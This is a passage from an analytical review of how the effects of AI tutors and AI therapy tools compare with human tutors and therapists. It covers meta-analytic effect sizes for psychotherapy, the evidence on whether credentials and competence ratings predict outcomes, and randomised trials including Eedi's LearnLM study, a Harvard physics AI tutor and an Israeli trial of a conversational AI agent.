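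| PET-PEESE | 0.18 |

Of the 688 meta-analyses whose confidence intervals included zero, 408 used PET-PEESE, the pair of regressions described earlier. Plessen and colleagues think it may overcorrect here, because it performs poorly when true effects vary widely, as they do in these trials. They conclude that the debate over whether therapy works for depression "can now end once and for all".

The 4,281 results are not independent, because they all draw on the same 415 trials, only 35% of which were at low risk of bias. If most of those trials exaggerate the effect, most of the meta-analyses will too, so 90% agreement among them does not mean a 90% chance that they are right. The 0.56 figure depends on how many combinations the team defined, so it does not estimate the effect of any particular therapy in any particular setting. The study is more useful for showing which choices affect the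 result. Correcting for publication bias made a larger difference than the comparison group or the quality of the trials.

A new programme's effect could be far from the standard average. *Does the use of pharmacotherapy interact with the effects of psychotherapy?*, a related meta-analysis, found an average effect of 0.71 SD, with a prediction interval from −0.48 to 1.91. If true effects follow a bell curve, about one therapy programme in eight would do worse than its comparison group, about the same proportion as in tutoring.

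### Publication bias or real differences?

Ulrich Schimmack, a psychologist who writes the blog Replication Index, did a new analysis in September 2026 because of the gap between 0.18 and the uncorrected averages. He raises the main objection to PET-PEESE, which is that it can count real differences between small and large trials as publication bias.

Schimmack used data that Munder, Geisshüsler and colleagues (2022) had collected to study how much treatment patients get in usual care. Before any exclusions, the average effect was 0.72 SD. PET, the first of the two regressions, lowered the estimate to −0.07, which would mean therapy does nothing. Schimmack then removed five results that looked too unusual to generalise, as well as all trials with a standard error above 0.30, the few trials in which therapy did worse than the comparison, and all non-Western trials.

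The remaining trials had an average effect of 0.50 SD, and the spread of true effects was a third as large as before. Trials with a waitlist had effects 0.23 SD larger than trials with usual care. After Schimmack accounted for the comparison group, the country and the type of therapy, the true effects ranged from about 0.24 to 0.76 SD. Three methods that model the selective publication of significant results in different ways gave averages between 0.45 and 0.53 SD. One estimated that non-significant benefits were about half as likely to be published as significant ones, but correcting for this barely changed the average.

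This is a good argument against taking the 0.18 literally. Controlling for differences between the trials halved the apparent bias. But the remaining half was just short of statistical significance, so these data do not rule out publication bias.

The exclusions also account for part of the fall from 0.72 to 0.50. Trials with a standard error above 0.30 have fewer than about 45 patients, and dropping them removes many of the results that publication bias inflates most, so this exclusion acts as a correction for small studies. By contrast, removing the trials with negative results raises the average and makes the effects look more consistent than they are.

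Replication Index presents 0.5 as the effect compared with usual care, but some of the trials behind that figure used waitlists, which produce larger effects. If a third of them did, an average of 0.50 would mean about 0.42 against usual care and 0.65 against a waitlist. The usual-care estimate is therefore closer to the corrected figure of 0.31 than 0.5 suggests. For therapy added to or compared with ordinary services, 0.3 to 0.5 SD seems the most reasonable estimate so far.

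### CBT for other disorders

AI therapists mostly offer some form of CBT, and not only for depression. *Cognitive Behavior Therapy for Mental Disorders in Adults* (Cuijpers, Harrer and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest source of human baseline figures. This set of meta-analyses applied the same methods to 11 disorders and covers 375 trials with 32,968 patients, all diagnosed through a clinical interview.

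Across all comparison groups, the effects ranged from 0.31 SD for bipolar disorder to 1.27 SD for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). The effect was also above 1.0 for specific phobias, such as a fear of spiders. It was between 0.5 and 1.0 for depression, panic disorder, social anxiety, generalised anxiety, obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and the two eating disorders, and below 0.5 for psychotic disorders.

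The comparison groups differed between disorders, so these effects are not simply a ranking of how well CBT treats each one. Trials for anxiety disorders, eating disorders, PTSD and OCD mostly used waitlists. Effects were above 0.94 SD in waitlist trials and ranged from 0.22 to 1.13 SD in care-as-usual trials. The waitlists may therefore explain part of why CBT's effect appeared larger for PTSD than for bipolar disorder. They are unlikely to explain all of it, because effects also varied widely among care-as-usual trials.

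This makes the average effect for a whole disorder a risky baseline, especially for an AI tested against usual care. The effects also varied widely between trials for most disorders, according to *One therapy, many disorders*, the National Elf Service's summary of the research. Adjusting for publication bias reduced the averages, but they remained statistically significant.

Dropout also varied by disorder. In the CBT groups, 8% of patients with specific phobias dropped out of the study, compared with 24% of those with PTSD. As with tutoring, if an AI's results include only people who completed treatment, they should be compared with a human baseline that also includes only completers, particularly for PTSD.

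The format of human therapy seems to matter less than the comparison group. *The effects of psychological treatment of perinatal depression* (Cuijpers and Karyotaki, 2021) describes an analysis of 155 trials of CBT for depression. Individual, group and telephone therapy and guided self-help did not differ reliably from one another. Their effects were between 0.87 and 1.02 SD against waitlists and between 0.47 and 0.72 SD against usual care, so every format had a larger effect against a waitlist than any format had against usual care. Self-help with no human support was significantly less effective than the other formats. It is the existing treatment most like an AI that patients use alone, but comparing an AI with it means comparing the AI with earlier software and books, not with therapists.

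### Which human figure answers which question

For depression, the figures can be matched to the kind of AI study they suit:

| What the AI study measured | Human figure from published trials | Human figure after corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Effect against a waitlist | 0.95 SD | About 0.75 SD |
| Effect against care as usual | 0.63 SD | About 0.3 to 0.5 SD |
| Improvement from start to finish, with no comparison group | 1.4 to 1.5 SD with therapy, 0.64 in usual care, 0.37 on a waitlist | No agreed figure |
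| Difference between patients treated by AI and by therapists | None needed, because the study supplies its own | |

The first row applies to Therabot, which its developers tested against a waitlist. The third row helps in judging apps that report only how much their users improved. Symptoms fall by about 0.60 SD in patients receiving usual care, so a similar fall among an app's users does not by itself show that the app is effective.

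The choice between the last two columns depends on the quality of the AI evidence. A small trial by the AI's own developer is exposed to the same biases as the small trials of human therapy, so the fair comparison is with the uncorrected figure of 0.63 SD. If such a trial found an effect of 0.60 SD against usual care, the AI would look almost twice as good as therapists when compared with the corrected figure of 0.31, but only because the human figure had been corrected and the AI figure had not. If a large, independent trial that counts every patient found an effect of 0.40 SD, the AI would seem to fall well short of the uncorrected 0.63, although human therapy might do no better under the same conditions.

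Effects in the 2024 data varied greatly even among trials with the same type of control. The pooled figures can therefore show whether an AI's result is in the range that human therapy achieves, but showing that the AI equals a therapist requires the direct comparison in the table's last row.

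## Whether credentials and rated skill predict better results

Researchers who compare an AI with "experts" usually pick those experts by their credentials, such as a teaching certificate, a therapist's licence or years of experience. Some also have other experts rate their skill. Either way, the researchers assume that people with better credentials or ratings get better results. The evidence for this is weak in both tutoring and therapy, even though some therapists get much better results than others.

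### Teachers and other tutors

The meta-analysis of human tutoring by Kraft and colleagues gives separate averages for different kinds of tutor. Paraprofessionals are school staff who support teachers but are usually not qualified teachers. All figures are in standard deviations (SD).

| Tutor | All trials | US programmes, standardised tests | Difference from teachers after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
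| Teacher | 0.38 | 0.31 | |
| Paraprofessional | 0.43 | 0.40 | −0.04 |
| College or graduate student | 0.40 | 0.36 | −0.08 |
| Another pupil | 0.36 | 0.43 | −0.06 |
| Other, mostly volunteers and community members | | | −0.16 |

The averages in the middle columns are misleading because the type of tutor varies with programme size. Pupils did the tutoring in 14% of programmes with fewer than 100 pupils, but in only 2% of those with 100 to 399. Teachers did it in 15% of the smallest programmes and in four of the 13 largest. Small programmes tend to have larger effects whoever does the tutoring, so the averages make pupils look better as tutors and teachers look worse. Schools may also give teachers the children who are hardest to help.

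The last column shows the differences after Kraft and colleagues controlled for programme size, subject, hours and other recorded features. Teachers then did better than every other group, but only their gap with volunteers was close to statistical significance. The estimates are also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval for paraprofessionals that runs from 0.21 SD worse than teachers to 0.13 SD better. An advantage of 0.21 SD would be as large as the effect of a typical US programme with several hundred pupils, so we can't conclude from these data that a teaching qualification makes no difference.

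*The Promise of Tutoring for PreK–12 Learning*, the smaller meta-analysis by Nickow and colleagues, found that effects tended to be largest when teachers or paraprofessionals did the tutoring. That comparison has the same weakness, because nobody assigned the tutors at random.

Kraft and colleagues knew of only one study that did so, and only for some of its pupils. In that study, from 2003, Mathes and colleagues compared teachers who taught groups of four or five with teachers who supervised pupils working in pairs. The effect was 0.70 SD for the teacher-led groups and 0.55 SD for the pairs. But group size differed as well as the tutor, and a teacher was present in both cases. For now, a developer whose AI matches certified teachers cannot assume that this is a harder test than matching trained college students.

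### Specialist and non-specialist therapists

Therapy researchers have tested credentials more directly. *Task-sharing and telemedicine delivery of psychotherapy to treat perinatal depression* (Singla, Silver and colleagues, 2025) reports on SUMMIT, a trial of 1,230 pregnant women and new mothers in the United States and Canada. The researchers randomly assigned each patient to a specialist or a non-specialist, and to remote or in-person sessions.

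According to the trial's protocol, *Scaling Up Maternal Mental healthcare by Increasing access to Treatment (SUMMIT)*, the specialists were psychologists, psychiatrists and social workers with at least five years' experience providing therapy. The non-specialists were nurses and midwives with no formal training in mental health care. Both groups learned behavioural activation, a short treatment that helps depressed people return to rewarding activities. An expert supervised the non-specialists while they treated patients.

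Patients started with an average of about 16 points on a 30-point depression questionnaire. Three months after randomisation, the average was 9.27 for patients of non-specialists and 8.91 for patients of specialists. The trial's non-inferiority margin, the largest shortfall that researchers agree in advance to count as "no worse", was 10% of the specialists' average, or 0.89 points. The difference was 0.36 points and the upper end of its 95% confidence interval was 0.86, so the non-specialists narrowly counted as no worse.

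The published intervals imply an SD of about 5 points, so the specialists' advantage was about 0.07 SD and is unlikely to exceed 0.17 SD. The advantage did not differ reliably between patients with mild, moderate and severe symptoms. Remote sessions also passed their test against in-person sessions. Before treatment, 61% of patients had wanted a specialist and 2% had wanted a non-specialist.

Raters also scored how closely the therapists followed the treatment, and the non-specialists got higher scores. These scores did not correlate with patients' symptoms at three months. A study that used only these scores would have ranked the non-specialists first, even though patients' results slightly favored the specialists.

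SUMMIT had no untreated group, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from therapy. If many of the women would have recovered anyway, even a highly skilled therapist could have added little. Singla and colleagues cite a review of 45 trials of non-specialists treating such patients, but most of those trials used an inactive control such as a waitlist. SUMMIT's human baseline also covers nurses and midwives with expert supervision, not nurses working alone.

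In another trial, *Technology-assisted cognitive-behavioral therapy for perinatal depression delivered by lived-experience peers* (2025), peers who had been through perinatal depression delivered CBT with the help of a digital tool. The remission rate was 8.9 percentage points higher than with the World Health Organization's standard programme, and the lower end of the confidence interval was 4.3 points. However, the standard programme was also designed for non-specialists, and the trial does not separate the peers' contribution from the software's.

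### Experience

Therapists don't seem to improve much with practice. In a 2016 study of 170 therapists and 6,591 patients by Goldberg and colleagues, outcomes got slightly worse as the therapists treated more people, according to *A secondary analysis investigating therapist-effects in a guided internet-based intervention for adults*. The same paper describes a study of 241 therapists and about 3,400 patients in which the change was close to zero.

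Its own data came from therapists who guided patients through online treatment for depression. In one trial, each additional 100 patients a therapist had treated was associated with 0.58 points less improvement on the PHQ-9, a 27-point depression questionnaire. In another, the figure was 0.05 points, with a confidence interval that included slightly more improvement.

Experienced therapists may take on harder patients, which would hide some of their improvement. They may also get too little feedback to learn from. *Does Practice Make Perfect?*, a pilot trial of a training course, describes a possible remedy called deliberate practice, in which therapists repeatedly rehearse particular skills with a coach and get immediate feedback. The method has worked in music and athletics. Until similar results are shown for therapy, ten years' experience is weak evidence of how a therapist's patients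 will do.

Trainees' results support the same conclusion, though less reliably. In *Effectiveness of cognitive behavioral therapy*, 64% of trainees' clients improved after an average of 11 sessions, compared with 58% who made a clinically significant recovery in an earlier summary of controlled trials. The comparison is indirect because the clients were different, and the studies may have defined improvement differently.

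### How much therapists differ

None of this means that all therapists are equally good. Saxon, Firth and Barkham (2016), in *The Relationship Between Therapist Effects and Therapy Delivery Factors*, analysed records from a National Health Service therapy service in one city. The data covered 4,034 patients with depression and 61 therapists, some of whom practised CBT and others counselling. After accounting for differences between patients, such as their initial symptoms and whether they had a job, the researchers split the remaining variation in improvement into a part between therapists and a part between patients of the same therapist:

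$$\rho = \frac{\text{variance between therapists}}{\text{total variance}} = \frac{2.117}{2.117+34.641} \approx 0.058$$

So therapists accounted for only 5.8% of the variation. The square root of 2.117 is about 1.5, so patients of a therapist one SD above average still improved by about 1.5 points more on the PHQ-9. This is about 0.24 SD, the threshold Cuijpers and colleagues suggested for an effect that matters to patients.

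Eight therapists were significantly better than average, ten were significantly worse, and the other 43 did not differ significantly from the average. On average, 64% of the better group's patients recovered, compared with 26% of the worse group's. The raw gap in improvement between these two groups was 5.7 points. If therapists' true effects follow a bell curve with the spread that Saxon and colleagues estimated, the gap between the best eight and the worst ten should be about 4.6 points, so luck and differences between patients probably explain some of the raw gap.

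The type of therapy mattered less than the person giving it. Patients improved by 0.8 points more with CBT than with counselling, but this difference was no longer significant once the model included the number of sessions and whether patients dropped out, and let the effects of both vary between therapists. Saxon and colleagues note that in earlier research, training, skill and experience predicted outcomes only weakly, while the quality of the relationship between therapist and patient predicted them better.

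### Ratings of competence and adherence

If credentials are a poor guide, expert ratings might identify good therapists instead. Collyer, Eisler and Woolgar (2019), in *Systematic literature review and meta-analysis*, distinguish two things raters look for, adherence (how accurately a therapist carries out the specified parts of a treatment) and competence (how skilfully they do it).

Webb, DeRubeis and Barber pooled the evidence on both in 2010. *Teacher Competence in Mindfulness-Based Cognitive Therapy for Depression* reports their result for competence in five studies of depression, a correlation of 0.28 with patients' outcomes. *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care* gives figures from other groups of studies, and the results vary widely:

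| Studies pooled | Correlation between competence and outcome | Variation in outcomes explained | Chance that the patient of the higher-rated therapist does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Various therapies, lower estimates | 0.03 to 0.07 | Under 1% | 51 to 52% |
| Various therapies, higher estimate | 0.17 | 3% | 55% |
| CBT for mixed disorders | 0.24 | 6% | 58% |
| Depression, five studies | 0.28 | 8% | 59% |
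| CBT for depression | 0.38 | 14% | 62% |

The third column is the square of the correlation. The last column is the chance that, for two patients picked at random, the higher rating goes with the better outcome. Assuming ratings and outcomes both follow bell curves, this chance is $\tfrac{1}{2}+\arcsin(r)/\pi$, which is 50% when there is no correlation.

Adherence predicts outcomes no better. Collyer and colleagues found an average effect of 0.096 in their meta-analysis of therapy for children and adolescents. *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy?* reports that this explains less than 1% of the variation in outcomes.

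A competence score can serve as the gold standard in an AI evaluation only if it predicts recovery. If an AI scores one standard deviation (SD) higher than human therapists, and competence and outcome correlate at 0.07, its patients would be predicted to do only 0.07 SD better, a difference too small to notice. If the correlation is 0.38, the predicted advantage is 0.38 SD, which is larger than some corrected estimates of the whole effect of therapy for depression.

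Even the higher prediction depends on two further assumptions: that competence causes the improvement, and that the link found among human therapists also holds for software. The first may be wrong because raters mostly judge sessions with real patients, and a motivated patient who is already getting better can make any therapist look skilful. The Limbic study's ratings are evidence about recovery only if both assumptions hold.

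### How a real benefit of expertise could be hidden

There are good reasons to think these correlations understate the value of skill. Ratings are noisy, partly because a therapist's performance varies from patient to patient, so raters need several sessions to judge someone reliably. Noise weakens a correlation by a predictable amount:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_{\text{rating}}\times R_{\text{outcome}}}$$

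$R$ is the reliability of each measure, from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a perfect measure. If the true correlation is 0.30, the rating has a reliability of 0.5 and the outcome has a reliability of 0.8, researchers would observe a correlation of only 0.19.

Therapists in research studies also tend to be similar in skill. Researchers select, train and supervise them, and may exclude anyone below a set standard. In *Adherence, Competence, and Alliance as Predictors of Long-term Outcomes*, a study of CBT for anxious young people, every therapist's average competence score was above the minimum for adequate competence. If the therapists in a study vary half as much in skill as therapists in general, a true correlation of 0.30 falls to about 0.16, even with no noise in the ratings. Adding the noise from the previous example lowers it to about 0.10.

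Branson and colleagues studied 43 CBT therapists and 1,247 patients in routine care and found that, overall, competence did not predict outcomes. But *The influence of therapy quality on outcomes from behavioural activation* reports that the most competent 10% of therapists in that study had better results and the least competent 10% had the worst. Competence ratings may therefore be useful for spotting very poor therapy, even if not for ranking the many therapists in the middle. However, each of those extreme groups contained only about four therapists.

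Finally, skill may matter less when the treatment is simple. *Heterogeneity in Patient-Reported Outcomes following Low-Intensity Mental Health Interventions* examined 38 therapists who gave brief, low-intensity treatment to 1,376 patients. Differences between therapists explained at most 1.3% of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 5% in more intensive therapy. In *Differential between-therapist effects in more versus less standardized therapies for depression*, outcomes differed more between therapists when they gave a flexible psychodynamic therapy than when they followed a CBT manual, but this was significant only for clinician-rated symptoms.

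Inexperience may also matter more in such settings. *Implementation of Cognitive Therapy for PTSD in routine clinical care* cites a meta-analysis in which therapists differed more if they were inexperienced or had no manual. It also mentions a PTSD trial in which one therapist, who was new to the treatment, had significantly worse results than the others. SUMMIT's non-specialists delivered a short treatment from a manual, so their success does not show that a nurse could replace a specialist in treating complex trauma.

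These arguments support the value of expertise more than they support the ratings. If a competence scale is too noisy to reveal a real link with recovery, an AI's score on it cannot show that the AI's patients would recover as well as a therapist's.

### Choosing experts for a baseline group

The best evidence that someone is an expert therapist is a record of good outcomes with similar patients, after allowing for how ill those patients were at the start. Such a record has to be long. The number of patients needed to measure a therapist's average with reliability $R$ is

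$$n = \frac{R}{1-R}\times\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$$

With the 5.8% therapist effect from Saxon and colleagues, a reliability of 0.8 requires about 65 patients per therapist. Even then, researchers should measure the baseline on new patients, because some of the best records will be partly due to luck.

Few AI researchers could recruit people this way. Those who can't should describe the group by what they know about it, such as "licensed CBT therapists with at least five years' practice", and claim only that the AI matched therapists of that kind. They should also recruit broadly enough to capture the differences between therapists, since a group of three or four could easily include an unusually good or bad one. For tutoring, the equivalent record is pupils' progress compared with that of similar pupils. Without such a record, reporting the tutors' training, supervision and programme is at least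 as important as reporting whether they were certified teachers.

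## Randomised trials that compare an AI with people directly

A trial that randomly assigns some people to an AI and others to a human supplies its own human baseline. The result still depends on how good that particular human group was:

$$A - H = (A - N) - (H - N)$$

$A$ and $H$ are the average outcomes of the AI group and the human group, and $N$ is what the same people would have achieved with neither. The AI group can do better than the human group because the AI helped a lot or because the humans helped very little. To tell these apart, a trial needs a third group with no human help. Three of the four randomised trials below have one.

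### Supervised AI and chat tutors

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) describes a trial of LearnLM, a version of Google's Gemini model adapted for teaching, with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15. The pupils came from five of the hundreds of British secondary schools that use Eedi, an online mathematics platform, in their ordinary lessons. The trial lasted seven weeks, and classes used the platform for about an hour a week.

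Pupils worked through short units of multiple-choice questions and got help if they answered the first question in a unit incorrectly. For 91 pupils, this was a pre-written hint that matched their mistake. The other 74 got a live text chat with a tutor. For each chat, the platform chose at random whether a human tutor wrote the messages or LearnLM drafted them for a human tutor, who could approve, edit or replace each draft before the pupil saw it. The same 17 tutors, all qualified teachers with extensive experience, did both jobs. The pupil's screen looked the same either way.

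The tutors approved 76.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged or after changing one or two characters, usually an emoji. They later reviewed their edits and found five factual errors and nothing harmful.

| Share of pupils who answered correctly | Pre-written hint | Human tutor | Supervised LearnLM | Human tutor's advantage over the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% | 0.94 SD |
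| Any question in the unit after the help | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% | 0.57 SD |
| First question on the next topic | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% | 0.10 SD |

The last column converts percentages into approximate effect sizes with a standard formula, in which $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two success rates:

$$d = \frac{\sqrt{3}}{\pi}\,\ln\frac{p_1/(1-p_1)}{p_2/(1-p_2)}$$

Pupils did about equally well with LearnLM and human tutors on the question they had just got wrong, with a 1.8-point gap that is well within the margin of error. On the next topic, answering a new question without help, pupils did 5.5 percentage points better after a session with LearnLM than after one with a human tutor (95% interval −1.4 to 12.4). The LearnLM team puts the probability that LearnLM was better at 93.6%, which is encouraging but leaves about one chance in 16 that it was no better.

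The human tutors' results also shrank as the test got broader, from 0.94 SD on the same question to 0.10 SD on the next topic. If the two estimates are independent, the interval for the human tutors' advantage over a pre-written hint on the next topic runs from about −0.7 to 9.7 percentage points. The human tutors may therefore have done no better than the hint on this measure, which is where LearnLM had its most impressive result.

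### Why the Eedi trial does not test AI alone

This trial compared teachers who had AI drafts to work from with teachers who wrote everything themselves. No pupil used LearnLM on its own. The trial therefore can't show that AI "can function as a reliable instructional tool on its own", which is the conclusion of Stanford SCALE's *Research Notes*, a summary of this trial and another.

The 76.4% approval rate may also make the supervision sound lighter than it was. The reported intervals imply roughly 400 supervised sessions of eight or nine drafts each. If the larger edits had been spread at random, only about one session in ten would have had none. The true share without larger edits is likely to be higher, because those edits were probably concentrated in difficult sessions. But an unsupervised AI would also be most likely to lose the pupil in those sessions.

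The tutors' reasons for editing support this concern. They changed the pace in 44.3% of edits, often because LearnLM kept asking questions after the pupil had lost patience. One tutor described pupils who had the right answer and wanted to leave when LearnLM suggested they "dig a little deeper". Another 19.5% of edits changed the tone, for example to greet a pupil the tutor had helped before. Without these changes, more pupils might have given up.

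Supervision could also have hidden part of LearnLM's advantage. Some tutors said they had learned new ways to question pupils from its drafts. If they used these in their own sessions, that would have improved the human results and narrowed the gap. Pupils also switched between the two kinds of session, so a good habit from one could have helped them in the other.

The human arm was far from the best tutoring available. The tutors could only type, they stepped in briefly after a mistake, and a pupil might get a different tutor next time. They may also have been busy with several pupils at once, since 14 of the 17 named help with supporting multiple pupils as LearnLM's most useful feature. In research on human tutoring, the programmes with the largest effects met in person several times a week.

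Eedi offers a plausible explanation for the result on the next topic. The developers had instructed LearnLM to ask pupils where they had gone wrong and let them correct the mistake themselves. The human tutors tended to quickly identify and correct the misconception, which got pupils through the current question but gave them less practice in thinking about their own mistakes. If this is right, LearnLM's advantage came from a teaching method that people could also use. A fairer test of AI against humans would train the tutors in the same method first.

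This makes the Eedi trial closer to research on AI assistance for tutors than its headline suggests. J-PAL's *Human-AI Cooperation to Improve Tutoring in the United States* describes a trial of Tutor CoPilot, which suggests replies to human tutors during online mathematics sessions. It covered 783 tutors and 1,013 pupils in nine schools. In both trials a person decided what the pupil read, although the tutors led the conversations in the Tutor CoPilot trial, while the AI wrote the first draft on Eedi.

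### An AI tutor and a university physics class

Greg Kestin, Kelly Miller and colleagues (2025) report a more dramatic result for AI in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*. They studied 194 students in an introductory physics course at Harvard. In one week, half the students learned a topic at home with an AI tutor while the others learned it in class. The next week, the groups swapped and learned a new topic. Because each student tried both methods, differences in ability between the groups can't explain the result.

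The AI tutor used GPT-4, but the researchers had written its lesson plan and given it worked solutions to every problem, so it did not have to solve the physics itself. Students took a short test on the topic before and after each lesson. The median gain with the AI was more than twice the gain in class, and the researchers estimated the effect at 0.73 to 1.3 SD. Students typically spent about 49 minutes on the AI lesson, compared with an hour in class.

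The class was a strong example of classroom teaching to compare the AI with. Highly rated instructors taught it by active learning, in which students spend most of the lesson solving and discussing problems instead of listening to a lecture. But an instructor with a full class can't give each student an hour of individual help. The students with the AI could work at their own pace, ask as many questions as they liked and get immediate feedback on every answer.

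Human tutors would have had the same advantages. The 1982 review of tutoring found an average effect of 0.84 SD over ordinary teaching on narrow tests, which is within the range Kestin and colleagues found for AI. The comparison is indirect, and the pupils in that review were mostly much younger, but it suggests that a good human tutor might also have outperformed the class. The trial is good evidence that a carefully prepared AI lesson can teach a topic better than a good class, but it doesn't show that the AI was better than a tutor.

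The trial also covered only two lessons, and human instructors taught the rest of the course. Each lesson introduced a small new topic and was followed immediately by a test written to match it. These conditions favoured a large effect, as they did in the experiments behind Bloom's two-sigma figure. The effect would probably be smaller on an exam covering a whole year of physics.

### Two Cambridge studies of mathematics tutoring

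In late 2026, two easily confused studies from different parts of the University of Cambridge favoured human tutors. News of both appeared within about a week.

Megan Ennion and Ros McLellan ran the first of these randomised trials at one English college for 16- to 18-year-olds. According to Eastmoney's *研究：AI辅导学生掌握难题方面表现不及教师* (2026), a report from the Chinese news agency Xinhua, the students worked on hard mathematics problems in two 20-minute rounds. One group had help from Khan Academy's AI tutor Khanmigo, another had one-to-one help from a teacher, and the third could only search the web, with AI features turned off. Khanmigo and the teachers gave hints but not answers.

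The researchers analysed answers from 149 students. Those with a teacher solved the most problems, and their ratings of the task's difficulty fell the most between rounds. Students with Khanmigo reported significantly more effort in the second round than those with a teacher. Afterwards, 19.2% of the Khanmigo group felt stressed, compared with 5.8% of the teacher group and 32% of the web-search group. The groups did not differ significantly in their willingness to take on hard problems later. That willingness depended mainly on how much students had already liked such problems before the study.

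The stress figures come from small groups. The percentages match 10 of 52 students with Khanmigo, 3 of 52 with a teacher and 16 of 50 with web search, and these group sizes add up to the 154 valid questionnaires. The 13-point difference between Khanmigo and the teacher is therefore a difference of seven students, with a rough 95% confidence interval from about 1 to 26 points.

Students may have reported more effort because Khanmigo kept them working at problems they would otherwise have abandoned, or because its hints were less useful and left more of the work to them. Ennion favours the first explanation, and thinks the teachers were better at noticing confusion and frustration and adjusting their help. The education writer Downes (2026), in *Human tutoring, generative AI tutoring and independent internet search*, quotes the paper's description of an AI tutor as "a qualitatively different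 kind of learning 'other'", one that may sustain engagement without everything a human tutor offers. The trial deliberately emphasised effort and stress. Ennion had argued in *How can we… examine the impact of interactions with LLM chatbot tutors* (2025) that researchers were neglecting how AI tutors affect students' behaviour and psychological engagement.

Students had help in both rounds, so the number of problems they solved measures performance with a tutor present. A teacher who gives a more revealing hint can raise that number without teaching the student anything. The researchers would have needed a later test, taken without help, to find out which group learned more.

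The other study comes from Cambridge University Press & Assessment, the university's publishing and exams organisation. Its December 2026 announcement, *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts*, says that teaching mathematics with AI is fast and largely accurate but less effective than one-to-one human tuition. Tes' *AI tutors 'less effective' than humans for teaching maths* (2026) adds that one AI tool struggled to give high-quality feedback. The researchers also called the evidence "lacking" for AI tutors, which the British government plans to provide to disadvantaged pupils.

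That summary gives neither the sample size nor the size of the gap. It also does not indicate that the researchers assigned pupils at random, so the result should not count as a randomised trial. Weak feedback from one tool is a useful warning to its developers, but other tools may do better. An AI can get the mathematics right and still explain a pupil's mistake badly, so the finding does separate two abilities that people often treat as one.

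### An AI agent and group therapy

The largest of these trials is in mental health. *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, JAMA Network Open, 2026) randomly assigned 995 Israeli university students with psychological distress to three groups: 336 used a conversational AI platform for 12 weeks, 331 were offered face-to-face group therapy, and 328 joined a waitlist.

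| Outcome after 12 weeks | AI compared with group therapy | AI compared with waitlist | Group therapy compared with waitlist, by subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety (21-point scale, lower is better) | −2.17 | −2.15 | +0.02 |
| Depression (27-point scale, lower is better) | No advantage reported | −1.99 | |
| Well-being (higher is better) | +5.72 | +9.16 | +3.44 |

Post-traumatic stress symptoms did not differ between the groups. For anxiety, the confidence intervals imply an SD of about 3.3 points, which makes the AI's advantage over both other groups about 0.65 SD. If the analysis adjusted for students' initial scores, the effect would be somewhat smaller in unadjusted SDs.

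The last column matters most for judging the human baseline. Students offered group therapy became no less anxious than students still waiting for help. With groups of this size, the confidence interval for the difference is roughly half a point either way, so group therapy is unlikely to have reduced anxiety by more than about 0.15 SD compared with waiting.

That is an unusually weak result for therapy, particularly against a waitlist. CBT's effects on anxiety disorders were above 0.94 SD in waitlist trials, and group treatment for depression worked about as well as individual treatment. Distressed students have less room to improve than those patients, who had diagnosed disorders. But the students in this trial had some room, since the AI group's anxiety fell by about two points more than the others'.

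Poor attendance could explain part of the result, because the average for group therapy includes any students who never attended. To explain all of it, attendance would have to have been extremely poor. Suppose group therapy reduced anxiety by 0.65 SD among students who attended, the same as the AI, and did nothing for the rest. The overall effect would then be 0.15 SD or less only if fewer than a quarter of the students attended.

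Israel's war with Iran may also have affected the comparison. The trial ran from April to October 2025, and the war came in June, near the end of the 12 weeks for students who had started early. It would have disrupted in-person meetings more than conversations on a phone. That would make the group therapy results a poor guide to what therapists normally achieve, though the AI's result would be no less real.

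Group therapy seemed to improve well-being, though it had no measurable effect on anxiety. Its advantage over the waitlist in well-being was 3.4 points, with a rough confidence interval of 0.4 to 6.5 points.

Shoshani and colleagues also asked students about their therapeutic alliance with the AI, meaning how much they felt they had a trusting, cooperative relationship with it. Students who reported a stronger alliance used the platform more and improved more. They may have improved because of the relationship, or they may have felt warmer towards the AI because they were already getting better. The same uncertainty affects research on human therapists.

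The trial supports the claim that this AI reduced anxiety in distressed students more than the group therapy they were offered. It doesn't show that the AI is as effective as an individual therapist, who can give all their attention to one patient, or that it would work for people with more severe illness.

### Why the results disagree

AI did better in the physics and therapy trials, and probably on the next topic in the Eedi trial, while teachers did better in Ennion and McLellan's. The trials compared different things, so these results conflict less than they seem to.

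Ennion thinks teachers were better than Khanmigo at noticing frustration and adjusting their help. On Eedi, supervising tutors did this for LearnLM when they changed its pace and tone. Pupils in both kinds of Eedi session therefore benefited from the skill that may explain why teachers did better at the English college, and LearnLM might have done worse without supervision.

A tutor who quickly puts a pupil back on track will help them finish more problems in 20 minutes. One who keeps asking questions may help them finish fewer but prepare them better for the next topic. If Eedi's explanation is right, human tutors could do better on problems finished and AI on readiness for the next topic, without the trials contradicting each other. Neither measure shows whether pupils would do better in an exam months later.

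The LearnLM team recommends longer trials in which each pupil has only one type of tutor and takes an external standardised test. Eedi says it plans a British trial that will use the STAR assessment to measure longer-term learning, and another in US school districts with the education company Imagine Learning.

Students in these trials received much less help than pupils in some tutoring programmes. Those in Ennion and McLellan's trial had 40 minutes of help, those in the physics trial had one AI lesson, and the Eedi pupils got help only when they made a mistake. Pupils in the large American tutoring trial, which found an effect of 0.055 SD, received 17 hours of tutoring, and some of Saga's programmes provided 50 hours or more.

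**Engagement.** Researchers running a short trial can make sure that students use the AI, but schools find this much harder. *Access is Not Enough* (2026) reports two randomised trials in which primary school pupils were given an AI reading platform and set times to use it. Nearly half of those who were meant to use it on their own never did, and the rest averaged two to five minutes a week. Adding an adult to keep pupils engaged increased use by one to four minutes a week. Education Week (2026) describes a research brief with a similar conclusion, that human oversight of AI tutors improves engagement but not achievement. Results from a supervised 40-minute session are therefore a poor guide to what the same AI would do over a school year. *One Click Away* covers two years of Khanmigo use in ordinary schools but includes no group with human tutors.

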